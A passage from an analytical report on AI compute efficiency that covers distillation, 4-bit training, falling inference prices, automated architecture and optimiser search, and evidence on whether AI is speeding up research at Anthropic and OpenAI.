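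Their evidence comes from much larger models than Kumar and colleagues studied, so it is more relevant to current practice. The problem remains, though, because developers lower the learning rate to improve the model, which usually makes the version they release harder to quantize than the ones before it.

### Counting the teacher

The compute for distillation has three parts. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, give a formula that, with the usual approximations, comes to

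compute ≈ 6·N_S·D_S + 2·N_T·D_S + 6·N_T·D_T

where S stands for the student and T for the teacher. The first term is the student's training, the second is running the teacher on the student's text, and the third is the teacher's own training. Suppose a developer trains a teacher with 30 billion parameters and a student with 3 billion, each on 600 billion tokens. The student's training takes 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP, the teacher's outputs take 3.6 × 10^22 and the teacher's training takes 1.1 × 10^23. The total is about 14 times what the student's training takes alone.

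Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, tested student and teacher models with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters. If a teacher already existed, distillation beat ordinary pretraining up to a compute threshold that was higher for larger students. Beyond that threshold, ordinary pretraining did as well or better. If the developer had to train a teacher just to make one student, ordinary pretraining always gave a better model for the same total compute. They also found that improving the teacher can eventually make the student worse, because the student can no longer imitate it.

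A company with a strong model can spread the compute used to train it over many students. Some students in these experiments outperformed their teachers, so a company might save some compute by using its last model to teach a larger successor. But that advantage also disappears once the successor is trained with enough compute.

### Training in 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic

Low-precision arithmetic can speed up training itself. According to Nvidia, developers already use 8-bit training widely. Compared with 16-bit numbers, its newest chips multiply 8-bit numbers twice as fast and 4-bit numbers four or six times as fast, depending on the chip. As with FlashAttention, this saves time and money but doesn't reduce the number of FLOP.

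Rounding to 4 bits at every step would normally ruin a training run. Nvidia's method keeps about 15% of the layers at higher precision, mostly near the end of the network, because training fails if every layer uses 4 bits. It mixes some blocks of numbers before rounding, so that one extreme value does not spoil the scale for the rest. It also rounds the corrections to the parameters up or down at random. A value of 2.3 has a 70% chance of becoming 2 and a 30% chance of becoming 3, so the errors average out.

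With this method, Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens. It scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 62.62% for the same model trained in 8 bits, but it scored about three points lower on coding. In June 2026, Nvidia released *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which has 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active. Nvidia trained it on 20 trillion tokens, mostly in 4-bit arithmetic. To estimate how much the lower precision raised the loss, Nvidia switched copies of the model to 16 bits at three points during training. The 4-bit version's loss was less than 0.4% higher on average.

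The damage seems to shrink as models grow. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports a gap of just under 1% for a model with 3 billion active parameters and under 0.6% for one with 8 billion. 4-bit training may also cause part of the network to stop learning early, though this needs more study. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that about three times as many parameters received no correction under 4-bit training.

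Whole training runs speed up by much less than the chips' peak figures suggest, because converting numbers between formats takes time and part of the model stays in 16 bits. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports a speedup of about 20% for a model with 4 billion parameters. Hu (2026), in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, measured both speed and loss for a model with 8 billion. A higher loss means that the developer needs extra compute to catch up, which one can subtract with the scaling exponent of 0.05 used earlier:

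| 4-bit method | Speed compared with 16-bit | Final loss above 16-bit | Speedup after allowing for loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's software | 1.47x | 1.34% | 1.1x |
| Nvidia's software, last four blocks in 16-bit | 1.44x | 0.87% | 1.2x |
| Hu's own software | 1.98x | 2.11% | 1.3x |

The last column is a rough guide, since Hu found that the methods ranked differently on benchmarks than on loss. If a much larger model ran twice as fast and lost only 0.4%, the net gain would be about 1.8x. A company that already trains in 8 bits would gain less from moving to 4.

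### The falling price of a fixed score

Compression has probably contributed more to the falling cost of running models. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated the cost of running several benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025 by multiplying the tokens each model used by the lowest price per token at the time. Among models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, the price of a given score fell by 5x to 10x a year.

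Some of that fall came from competition and cheaper chips. A separate analysis of open-weight models reduces the effect of competition, because anyone can run these models and sellers can't charge much more than the hardware costs. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, the price for open-weight models fell 4.6x a year. Dividing by 1.43x for cheaper hardware leaves 3.2x, with a 90% interval of 1.5x to 6.8x. At 3.2x a year, a hundredfold saving in running costs would take about four years.

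The result depends heavily on which models Gundlach and colleagues included. When they include all the open-weight models, the figure for GPQA-Diamond is 0.85x, which would mean that a given score became slightly more expensive, though the interval of 0.4x to 1.7x is also consistent with no change. They suggest that many developers were aiming for something else, such as speed. The 3x rate describes the best-value models rather than the typical one. Over the same period, the cost of running the top-scoring model rose by 3x to 18x a year, because the best models were larger and reasoned at greater length.

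In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes accepts the 3x figure and credits most of it to distillation. A reader objected that distillation should give a single gain when developers first adopt it, after which small models improve only as fast as large ones. Byrnes replied that improvement at that rate is enough to keep prices falling. A company might distill one model into a student with 100 billion parameters, and later use a better teacher to get the same score from a student with 40 billion, which is cheaper to run.

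Byrnes's explanation makes sense, but he did not check how many of the cheap models were distilled, and Gundlach and colleagues name mixture of experts as another possible cause. If Byrnes is right, part of the saving in running costs comes from spending more on training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that cutting inference compute tenfold through distillation, or by training small models for longer, takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. The paper still treats the similar rates of efficiency gain for training and inference as agreement between two measurements, while Byrnes thinks the similarity is a coincidence.

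### Capability per parameter

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, claim a much faster rate. They define a model's capability density as

density = parameters a reference model would need for the same score ÷ the model's actual parameters

"Densing Law of LLMs" estimated the density (capability per parameter) of 29 open models on five benchmarks and found that the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, or roughly 12x a year. For example, MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released four months after Mistral-7B, matched it with 35% of the parameters.

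Running costs fell more slowly than the 12x a year that the drop in parameters would suggest, given that the compute needed to generate a token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. One reason is that newer models often generate more tokens per answer, which the price study counts and density ignores. Density also rises when a developer trains a small model for longer, because the calculation assumes that the reference model was trained on only 1 trillion tokens. Kumar and colleagues report that Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 2,000 tokens per parameter, or 16 trillion in total. By Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, a reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens would need about 86 billion parameters to match the resulting loss. Llama 3 8B would therefore have a density of about 11 without any improvement in the algorithm, but its training would take 16 times as much compute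 as training the same model on 1 trillion tokens.

Xiao and colleagues also found that pruned and distilled models usually had a lower density than the models they came from, meaning that compression reduced their ability by more than their smaller size would suggest. This doesn't contradict Byrnes, since a distilled model can be less dense than its teacher and still better than an older model of its own size.

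The gains in density also don't seem to extend to factual knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested how well 100 open-weight models recall facts. At a fixed size, accuracy rose by less than 2 percentage points a year, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the densing law applied to facts, accuracy should have risen by about 15 points a year. Density had nevertheless risen on reasoning tests. A model with a hundredth of the parameters might one day reason as well as today's large models, but on this evidence it would have to look up many of the facts they store.

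## What automated research has found so far

Developers began to automate the search for better neural networks long before AI systems could read papers or write code. In 2016, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google trained one network to propose designs for another. They trained each design and rewarded the first network according to how well the design performed. They tried 12,800 designs, using up to 800 GPUs at a time, and the best one roughly matched the best human-designed image classifiers on a small dataset.

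In neural architecture search, people choose the components and an algorithm searches for a good way to combine them. In 2019, Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar tested how much the algorithm mattered. They combined the same components at random, and the resulting designs came close to those of the leading search methods and sometimes beat them. Much of the method's success had therefore come from people's choice of components.

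Two later searches at Google produced methods for language models. Primer, a Transformer variant from 2021, came from an evolutionary search over programs. Its designers reported that it cut training compute by 4x at 500 million parameters, compared with an older Transformer, and by about 3x at 1.9 billion. One of its changes, squaring the output of the activation function, was later part of the largest single gain in the nanoGPT speedrun. Lion, from 2023, was among the optimisers that saved at most about 1.4x in Wen and colleagues' retests.

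### AlphaEvolve

Newer systems use language models to propose the changes. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that keeps a database of programs. Language models rewrite the promising ones, automatic tests score each new version, and the best versions become starting points for the next round. The method works only where a computer can measure success.

AlphaEvolve found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication used in training Google's Gemini models. This made the step 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which implies that the step took only about 5% of the training time. Even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. AlphaEvolve also sped up an implementation of FlashAttention by up to 32.5% and found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. These gains are worth a lot of money at Google's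 size, but they save time or make use of idle capacity without reducing the number of FLOP.

One result did reduce the number of operations. AlphaEvolve found a new algorithm that multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. This saves only 2% of the multiplications. Developers rarely train with methods of this kind because the extra additions and memory traffic outweigh the saving on current chips.

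A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported larger gains at other companies. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest Transformers. The chemistry software company Schrödinger achieved a speedup of about 4x in training models that predict the forces between atoms. The announcement gives no details of how well engineers had optimised either model beforehand. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with AlphaEvolve, describes the usual starting program as naive and unoptimised, which makes large speedups easier to reach.

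### ASI-Arch and its 105 architectures

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, used language models to design whole architectures. They first released the work as "AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery", after the DeepMind program that beat a world champion at Go. Their system, ASI-Arch, searched for better forms of linear attention, starting from a 2024 design called DeltaNet. One agent proposed a design and wrote the code, another trained the model, and a third analysed the results to guide the next round. The system could also look up ideas from about 100 papers.

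ASI-Arch ran 1,773 experiments on models with 20 million parameters, and 1,350 of the designs beat DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues retested about 150 of them at 340 million parameters, and 105 beat the existing designs. They then trained five at 1.3 billion parameters. The best averaged 52.0% on 14 tests, compared with 51.0% for DeltaNet and 51.4% for Mamba2, a strong human design.

The gain held at the larger scale, but it is small and may be partly noise, since Gated DeltaNet, a published improvement on DeltaNet, scored 0.6 points below the original in the same comparison. The best new design also had a 2.7% lower loss than DeltaNet on Wikipedia text. With the scaling exponent of 0.05 used earlier, that equals a compute gain of about 1.7x for the same amount of training text. However, the five new designs trained at 68% to 82% of DeltaNet's speed and used 42% to 99% more memory. The slower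 training reduces the gain to a time saving of perhaps 1.2x to 1.4x.

Xu and colleagues point out that the number of successful designs rose almost in proportion to the number of experiments. But they compared every design with the same baseline, so 105 small improvements on DeltaNet do not add up to one large improvement. Three-quarters of all attempts beat that baseline, so it was probably not hard to beat. They also applied lessons from the search to three other families of models. The weakest family gained 2.05 points, while the other two gained 0.35 and 0.14.

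Few of the ideas were new. A language model classified the parts of the 105 designs and traced 48.6% to published papers, 44.8% to the system's earlier experiments and 6.6% to original ideas. The successful designs mostly used familiar components such as gates and convolutions. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) describes a successor to the system that also searches for better training data and training algorithms. It reports the same 1,773 rounds and 105 designs for its architecture search, so those results add no independent evidence.

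### Reproducing known improvements

The nanoGPT speedrun lets researchers compare agents with people on the same problem. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, gave agents the code for one record and asked them to match the next, for 19 of the early records. They measured how much of the human gain each agent recovered:

fraction recovered = (old record − agent's time) ÷ (old record − new record)

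If people had cut the time from ten minutes to eight and an agent reached nine and a half, it recovered 25%.

Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the gain on average. The best recovered about 40% when given pseudocode for the human solution, and 46% when also given a description and a short paper about it. The agents did worse when they had to build on their own earlier code. The best recovered about 60% of the first gain, 20% of the second and none of the third. Generating many separate attempts and keeping the best generally worked as well as the more elaborate search methods, much as random search had in 2019.

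Those agents used models from early 2025, such as OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the results are out of date as a measure of what agents can do. Between late 2025 and early 2026, four official speedrun records credited an AI agent alongside a person. Their changes included faster low-level code and a better learning-rate schedule. One agent also found that one of the program's settings had not been working for months. In 2026, AI-driven work at Recursive cut the record time by a further 3%.

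### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a program that lets an agent edit about 630 lines of training code. The agent changes the code, trains a small model for five minutes and keeps the change if the result improves. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Together, they made a larger but still small model train 11% faster.

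The larger model was nanochat, which Karpathy had already tuned by hand. The leaderboard in the *nanochat* repository records how long it takes to match GPT-2 on eight H100 chips. adlrocha, in *Auto-research*, gives the result of the first autoresearch run, and RepoPilot, an automated summary of the repository, gives a later one:

| Change | Hours before and after | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model and 8-bit arithmetic | 3.04 to 2.91 | 1.04x |
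| Larger batches | 2.91 to 2.76 | 1.05x |
| New training dataset | 2.76 to 2.02 | 1.37x |
| First round of autoresearch | 2.02 to 1.80 | 1.12x |
| Second round of autoresearch | 1.80 to 1.65 | 1.09x |

The two rounds of autoresearch together gained 1.22x, less than switching to a better dataset did. That is still an impressive gain to make within days on a well-tuned program.

Most of the changes were tuning. A log that Garry's List reproduces from another run shows 83 experiments and 15 kept changes, mainly to learning rates, batch size and the length of text that attention covers. One of Karpathy's runs also fixed an omission that people had not noticed in months of work. Part of the network lacked regularisation, a constraint that keeps parameters from growing too large.

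Some of this tuning may not suit longer runs. In the log, the agent halved the batch size to fit more training steps into five minutes, whereas nanochat's developers had sped up the full run by making batches larger. According to the *autoresearch* repository, the program finds the best model for one machine and one time limit.

Some critics said that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, an older family of methods that includes neural architecture search. He replied that the older methods were useless by comparison, because his agent could write any code, learn from previous experiments and search the internet. The agent does have far more freedom, but in these runs it mostly adjusted settings that AutoML could also have adjusted.

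### Two weeks of optimiser research

The AI company Prime Intellect gave agents a harder task and much more compute. Its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a version of the contest in which entrants can change only the optimiser and related settings, and try to use as few training steps as possible. Two agents, one based on GPT-5.5 and one on Claude Opus 4.7, ran about 10,000 experiments over two weeks. They lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, a gain of 1.02x.

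This took about 14,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H200s. A 2% reduction saves more than that only in a training run of over 700,000 chip-hours, and nobody has shown that this reduction holds at that scale. The contest also sets no time limit, so the extra arithmetic in a more complicated optimiser could cancel out the 2% saving.

The agents were good at adjusting settings and combining other people's methods. The winning version relied on several variants of Muon and SOAP that people had published during the contest. In one run where Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline. The agents also made mistakes that could make a good idea look bad, such as testing a new optimiser without first adjusting the learning rate. Prime Intellect calls its set-up rough and regards the results as a lower bound on what agents can do.

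### A team with 16 scientific backgrounds

The closest test so far of whether AI can gain from combining fields came out in October 2026. In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) gave each of 16 copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a guide of about 2,000 words to a different field, such as streaming algorithms, dynamical systems or Bayesian filtering, which estimates a changing quantity from noisy data. The agents kept private notes, could see one another's results, and spent 80 rounds trying to improve Gated DeltaNet-2 (GDN2), a linear-attention design published the same year.

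The best result, Context-First DeltaNet, adds a second memory to GDN2. The original memory gives a different answer to each query, while the new one contributes the same context to all queries. When a prediction is wrong, the model first corrects the shared context, then uses the original memory to fix any remaining error. Four agents developed the idea in turn, including specialists in linear attention, adaptive filtering and predictive representations. The predictive representations specialist introduced this order of correction after the opposite order had improved the loss but weakened other abilities.

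Liu and colleagues compared the two designs at equal training FLOP. With the same scaling exponent of 0.05, the lower loss corresponds to a compute efficiency gain of about 1.2x at 150 million parameters and 1.15x at 1.3 billion, so the gain mostly held in a model almost nine times larger. However, the study used the same learning rate for every design, and a small tuning error could explain a difference of this size.

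They also repeated the search without the scientific backgrounds. The best design from this search improved on GDN2 by only about half as much on their combined score. The search stopped making progress after round 22, while the full team found its best design in round 68. This is some evidence that knowledge from different fields helps, though they ran each version of the search only once.

The combined score was also flawed. A third of it came from a test of whether the model could find a passage hidden in a long text, and the test supplied the first token of the answer. On one task with 4,096 tokens of text, the new design scored 98% and GDN2 scored 25%. When the models had to produce the whole answer, the new design scored 1% and GDN2 scored 19%. Across all such tasks, the new design's lead shrank from 21 points to 4, and at 1.3 billion parameters it was 0.4 points.

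### Why a 52-fold speedup is not a compute multiplier

The largest speedup comes from a test Anthropic runs each time it releases a model. It gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3x speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

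The 52x speedup was measured against starting code that left a lot of room for improvement, not the best code in use. If the starting code used 0.8% of a chip's theoretical speed and the rewritten code used 40%, the program would run 50 times as fast while performing the same number of FLOPs. For frontier training runs that already use 40%, the limit is the 2.5x given earlier. A frontier run is also spread over thousands of chips, which causes delays that a small program doesn't have.

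Anthropic warns in a footnote that the figure "should not be read as a real-world training speedup". It considers the comparison between models more informative, since the task stayed the same while the result rose about 17-fold in a year. That rise is strong evidence that AI has become much better at optimising code, but little evidence of how much is left to optimise in a frontier training run.

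### Smaller gains from better starting points

The gains from recent systems shrink quickly as the starting point improves:

| Search | Starting point | Gain | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's task | Unoptimised training code | 52x in speed | The same small model |
| Context-First DeltaNet | Recent linear-attention design | about 1.15x in compute | 1.3 billion parameters |
| Autoresearch, first round | Hand-tuned nanochat | 1.12x in speed | About the size of GPT-2 |
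| Prime Intellect's agents | Current human record | 1.02x in steps | 124 million parameters |
| AlphaEvolve | Gemini's training software | 1.01x in speed | Gemini |

None of these systems came close to 10x against a strong baseline. The largest published saving in training compute from an automated search is still Primer's 4x over an older Transformer, from 2021. Schrödinger's 4x is a gain in speed from an unknown starting point.

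Most of the gains came from tuning or engineering. Autoresearch and Prime Intellect's agents mainly adjusted settings and combined known methods, and AlphaEvolve's gains in training came from faster code. ASI-Arch and the 16-agent team designed new architectures, but mostly by rearranging familiar parts. AlphaEvolve's matrix algorithm comes closest to a new principle, but it has had no reported effect on training.

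None of the gains clearly came from neuroscience. The 16-agent team had no neuroscientist, although some members specialised in memory and continual learning, which neuroscientists also study. Chip design has contributed more. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in one of Google's AI chips, and Google DeepMind says Google now regularly uses AlphaEvolve to design the next generation. But DeepMind doesn't say how much faster these changes make the chips, and the changes don't reduce the number of FLOP used.

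Small gains are less of a problem for the view that savings build up steadily. Anthropic argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude does this work well. Reaching 100x would take about 23 gains the size of the 1.22x from Karpathy's two rounds, if each multiplied fully with the rest. Prime Intellect's result suggests that the gains get smaller as the easy improvements run out.

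Agents may also have missed large savings because these searches tested ideas on very small models, and the largest past savings grew with scale. *SLDBench v2* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) let agents choose which small experiments to run before predicting the results of larger ones. The agents preferred experiments that needed little compute, and used only 8% to 44% of what the full set would have taken. Some still predicted well, but others did not observe the conditions they needed to.

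### What companies may be keeping secret

All of this evidence is public, and companies have good reasons to hide their best results. A method that cut compute use tenfold would be among a company's most valuable secrets, because publishing it would give every competitor the same saving. The fact that no such method appears in the literature is therefore only weak evidence that no company has found one. Companies also choose which successes to announce, so the published gains may be better than their typical results.

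*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) finds large gaps in the public data on how far AI has automated AI R&D. Existing benchmarks mostly test software engineering and provide little evidence on whether AI can generate and choose good research ideas. The paper recommends that companies track measures such as how they divide their compute, and that governments set up confidential reporting for figures too commercially sensitive to publish.

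The public searches were also small. The 16-agent team used about 10^21 FLOP in total to train models during its search, a hundred-thousandth of a 10^26 FLOP training run. A leading company could give its agents thousands of times more compute, test their ideas on much larger models and let them study years of unpublished experiments. The public results are good evidence of what agents can find with small compute budgets and published knowledge, but they can't rule out much larger discoveries inside a company.

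## Whether AI has already sped up efficiency gains at the leading laboratories

If AI were making much larger discoveries inside companies than in public, those companies' models should be improving faster than before. In 2026, Anthropic let METR look for signs of this in its internal records, OpenAI published its pretraining losses, and Google DeepMind reported on its own pace. Progress has probably sped up at Anthropic, and OpenAI's pretraining losses have fallen much faster. It is less clear how much of this acceleration was caused by AI, or how much of it came from using compute more efficiently.

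### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x.

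The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal capabilities index. METR estimates that AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and most of those versions fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers gave 1.4 times. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

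Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could show a single jump, at Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, with no other change in pace. Adding the newer, unreleased models makes that less plausible and raises the estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x. A jump may still be part of the explanation, since dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well.

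METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration that began in late 2025. It thinks factors other than AI played a large part at first, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, though this share is a subjective guess. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI was mostly helping people do research. It could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though researchers described early signs of such contributions.

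Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress, which would have been the most direct evidence on compute efficiency. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster.

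Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a calculation that is now public, METR used the private version of the same document to find that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97x. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of July 2026 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

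### From faster progress to compute multipliers

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, used METR's central estimate to work out how much AI must be helping researchers. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Her argument has four steps:

| Step | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Overall capability grows faster | METR's central estimate is right, and AI is the main cause | 2x as fast |
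| Compute multipliers grow faster still | Training compute keeps growing at its old rate | 2x to 3x as fast |
| Researchers must be working much faster | Labour and experiment compute matter equally, and AI brings no extra compute | 4x to 9x labour uplift |
| The uplift has to keep growing | Improvements get harder to find | about 10x labour uplift today |

The second step follows from the definition of effective compute, since compute multipliers supply only part of its growth. Let g be the speed of overall progress compared with the past, and s the share of past progress that came from compute multipliers. If training compute grows no faster than before, compute multipliers must now grow (g − 1 + s)/s times as fast. With g = 2, this gives 3x if s is a half and 2.5x if s is two-thirds. Cotra estimates about 2.5x to 3x, which she widens to 2x to 3x because the size of the speed-up and AI's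 share of it are uncertain.

The third step weights labour and compute equally, so labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up. The result is sensitive to those weights. The required uplift is 3.5x to 7.4x with Greenblatt's preferred labour exponent of 0.55, and 10x to 39x with his low value of 0.3.

The last step allows for diminishing returns. Before AI helped much, hiring and growth in compute were enough to offset the rising difficulty of finding new improvements. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so an uplift that doubled the pace at first would no longer double it after several months. Cotra settles on an uplift of about 10x, which she calls very uncertain. By this she means that each researcher does ten days of work in one, which is more valuable than having ten times as many researchers.

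Kaplan's disclosure about training compute could raise or lower the result of the second step. If Anthropic's training runs grew more slowly in 2026 than before, the growth of compute multipliers must have sped up by more than Cotra calculates. If the runs had hardly grown in the earlier period either, nearly all progress was already coming from algorithms and data, and compute multipliers would need to grow only twice as fast to double capability growth.

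### What surveys and code counts show

Cotra notes that her 10x figure is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal Slack polls in October, staff used emoji reactions to estimate how much the best internal model sped up their own work, and the average answer was about 12 times. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

There are good reasons for that caution. In METR's early-2025 trial, open-source programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had actually made them about 20% slower. When METR later tried to update the experiment, many developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably biased the measured speed-up downwards. METR had also judged an earlier Anthropic staff survey to be weak evidence because the sample was small, the answers were coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one.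 In Redwood Research's post on a later survey, Greenblatt asked what the question had been and how long people had spent on it. METR still considers surveys a useful complement to other evidence because they are cheap and can cover questions that are hard to study otherwise.

Counts of code offer a partial check. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated the labour uplift this implies with the formula

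U = M^β

where U is the uplift, M is the increase in code and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is about 2.8. The result hardly changes if coding and other work are better or worse substitutes for each other than the formula assumes. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the uplift falls to between 2.3x and 2.7x, and Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5x.

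Kwa acknowledges that lines of code are a poor measure of useful work. If AI writes 1.83 times as many lines for the same function, a rough figure from the 2025 trial, his estimate falls to about 2x. People also use AI to write programs they would never have bothered to write by hand. But his formula leaves out any help from AI with reading, planning or analysing results.

By the same formula, a 10x uplift from coding alone would require 100 times as much code. Kwa's figure is for the spring, and the models improved over the summer, so it doesn't contradict 10x in October. But reaching 10x would take either a very large rise in a few months or a lot of help with work other than coding.

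People also disagree about how much a given uplift speeds up progress. When staff reported a 4x uplift from Mythos Preview in the spring, Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace would take roughly ten times that uplift. If progress is a power function of labour, this implies an exponent of about 0.2, so the staff's 12x would speed up overall progress by only about 1.6x. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, a 3.5x uplift would double the pace of algorithmic progress, and 12x would make it almost four times as fast. Better surveys would not settle this disagreement, because it is about the value of the extra work.

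### More compute for experiments

Cotra's third step assumes that Anthropic's experiment compute grew no faster than before. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that this is unlikely, because a company has a strong incentive to give its researchers more chips when they can test many more ideas.

If AI makes researchers k times as productive and the company also multiplies its experiment compute by k, then with Greenblatt's exponents progress speeds up by a factor of k too. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%. Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% that METR credits to AI. *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), Barlark's summary of Tadepalli's post, gives the result as 44% for AI, 36% for compute and 20% unexplained.

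METR's findings are consistent with this. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is different from experiment compute. It also expected no significant shortage of experiment compute over the following year, and Tadepalli thinks that is because Anthropic can assign more. One Anthropic researcher said that code no longer limited the work and that only ideas and compute did.

Tadepalli's split describes what a well-run company would do, and he has no figures for what Anthropic did. It also assumes that each extra chip costs the company as much as the last, although the company has to buy the extra chips or divert them from training and serving customers. If the cost rises steeply, the company adds less compute and AI's share is larger. By his calculation, that share reaches 80% only if the cost of an extra unit rises about 2.5x with every doubling of compute.

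How much of the gain to credit to AI rather than to extra compute also depends on what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought more chips because AI had made experiments easier to run, one could credit AI with the whole gain. But the distinction matters for a forecast that assumes a fixed stock of chips, because the gain from extra compute would not recur.

Tadepalli's assumption would also greatly change Cotra's result. If experiment compute rose in step with labour, an uplift of only 2x to 3x could make compute multipliers grow 2x to 3x as fast, before allowing for diminishing returns. That range includes Kwa's estimate of 2.5x. An acceleration of the size METR found would therefore not require a tenfold uplift.

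### The timing of Anthropic's acceleration

Anthropic's pace picked up in October 2025, before its AI systems were doing much research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August, under human supervision. AI can help a lot without leading a project, so these estimates don't rule out an earlier effect, but they make AI an unlikely explanation for the start of the acceleration.

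Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview supports the same conclusion. After interviewing the people involved, the company wrote in April 2026 that the gains it could identify came from human research done without significant help from the AI models of the time. According to the system card, as Kwa quotes it, AI's contribution was also "well short of" a sustained doubling of the pace and was mainly in engineering rather than research judgement.

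The LessWrong writer nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic's recent acceleration could have the same cause as OpenAI's about a year earlier, large-scale reinforcement learning, rather than AI assistance. The capability of the industry's best models began to rise about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI found the same timing in several measures. Looking at each company separately, nostalgebraist found that this change came from OpenAI, and that Anthropic's models did not begin to improve faster until late 2025. Each company sped up once, by a similar factor. Nobody credits AI assistance for OpenAI's acceleration, because the coding agents of 2024 were too weak.

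This is a serious objection to using a sustained faster pace as evidence of AI help, because OpenAI's faster pace also lasted, without help from capable agents. But Anthropic released a model with a reasoning mode in February 2025, so the explanation works only if reinforcement learning didn't become important there until some months later. METR also examined internal data on reinforcement learning and still attributed most of the October 2026 acceleration to AI. Its view that other factors mattered at the start is compatible with nostalgebraist's account of late 2025. The two disagree about what has kept the pace high since then, and most of the evidence that could settle this is redacted.

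If reinforcement learning caused a one-time speedup, Anthropic's progress should continue near its new pace, but it should speed up again if AI is the main cause and its help keeps growing.

### OpenAI's pretraining losses

OpenAI tested 13 models released since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of code from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the results. In their fit, the fall becomes roughly seven times as fast from February 2026. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

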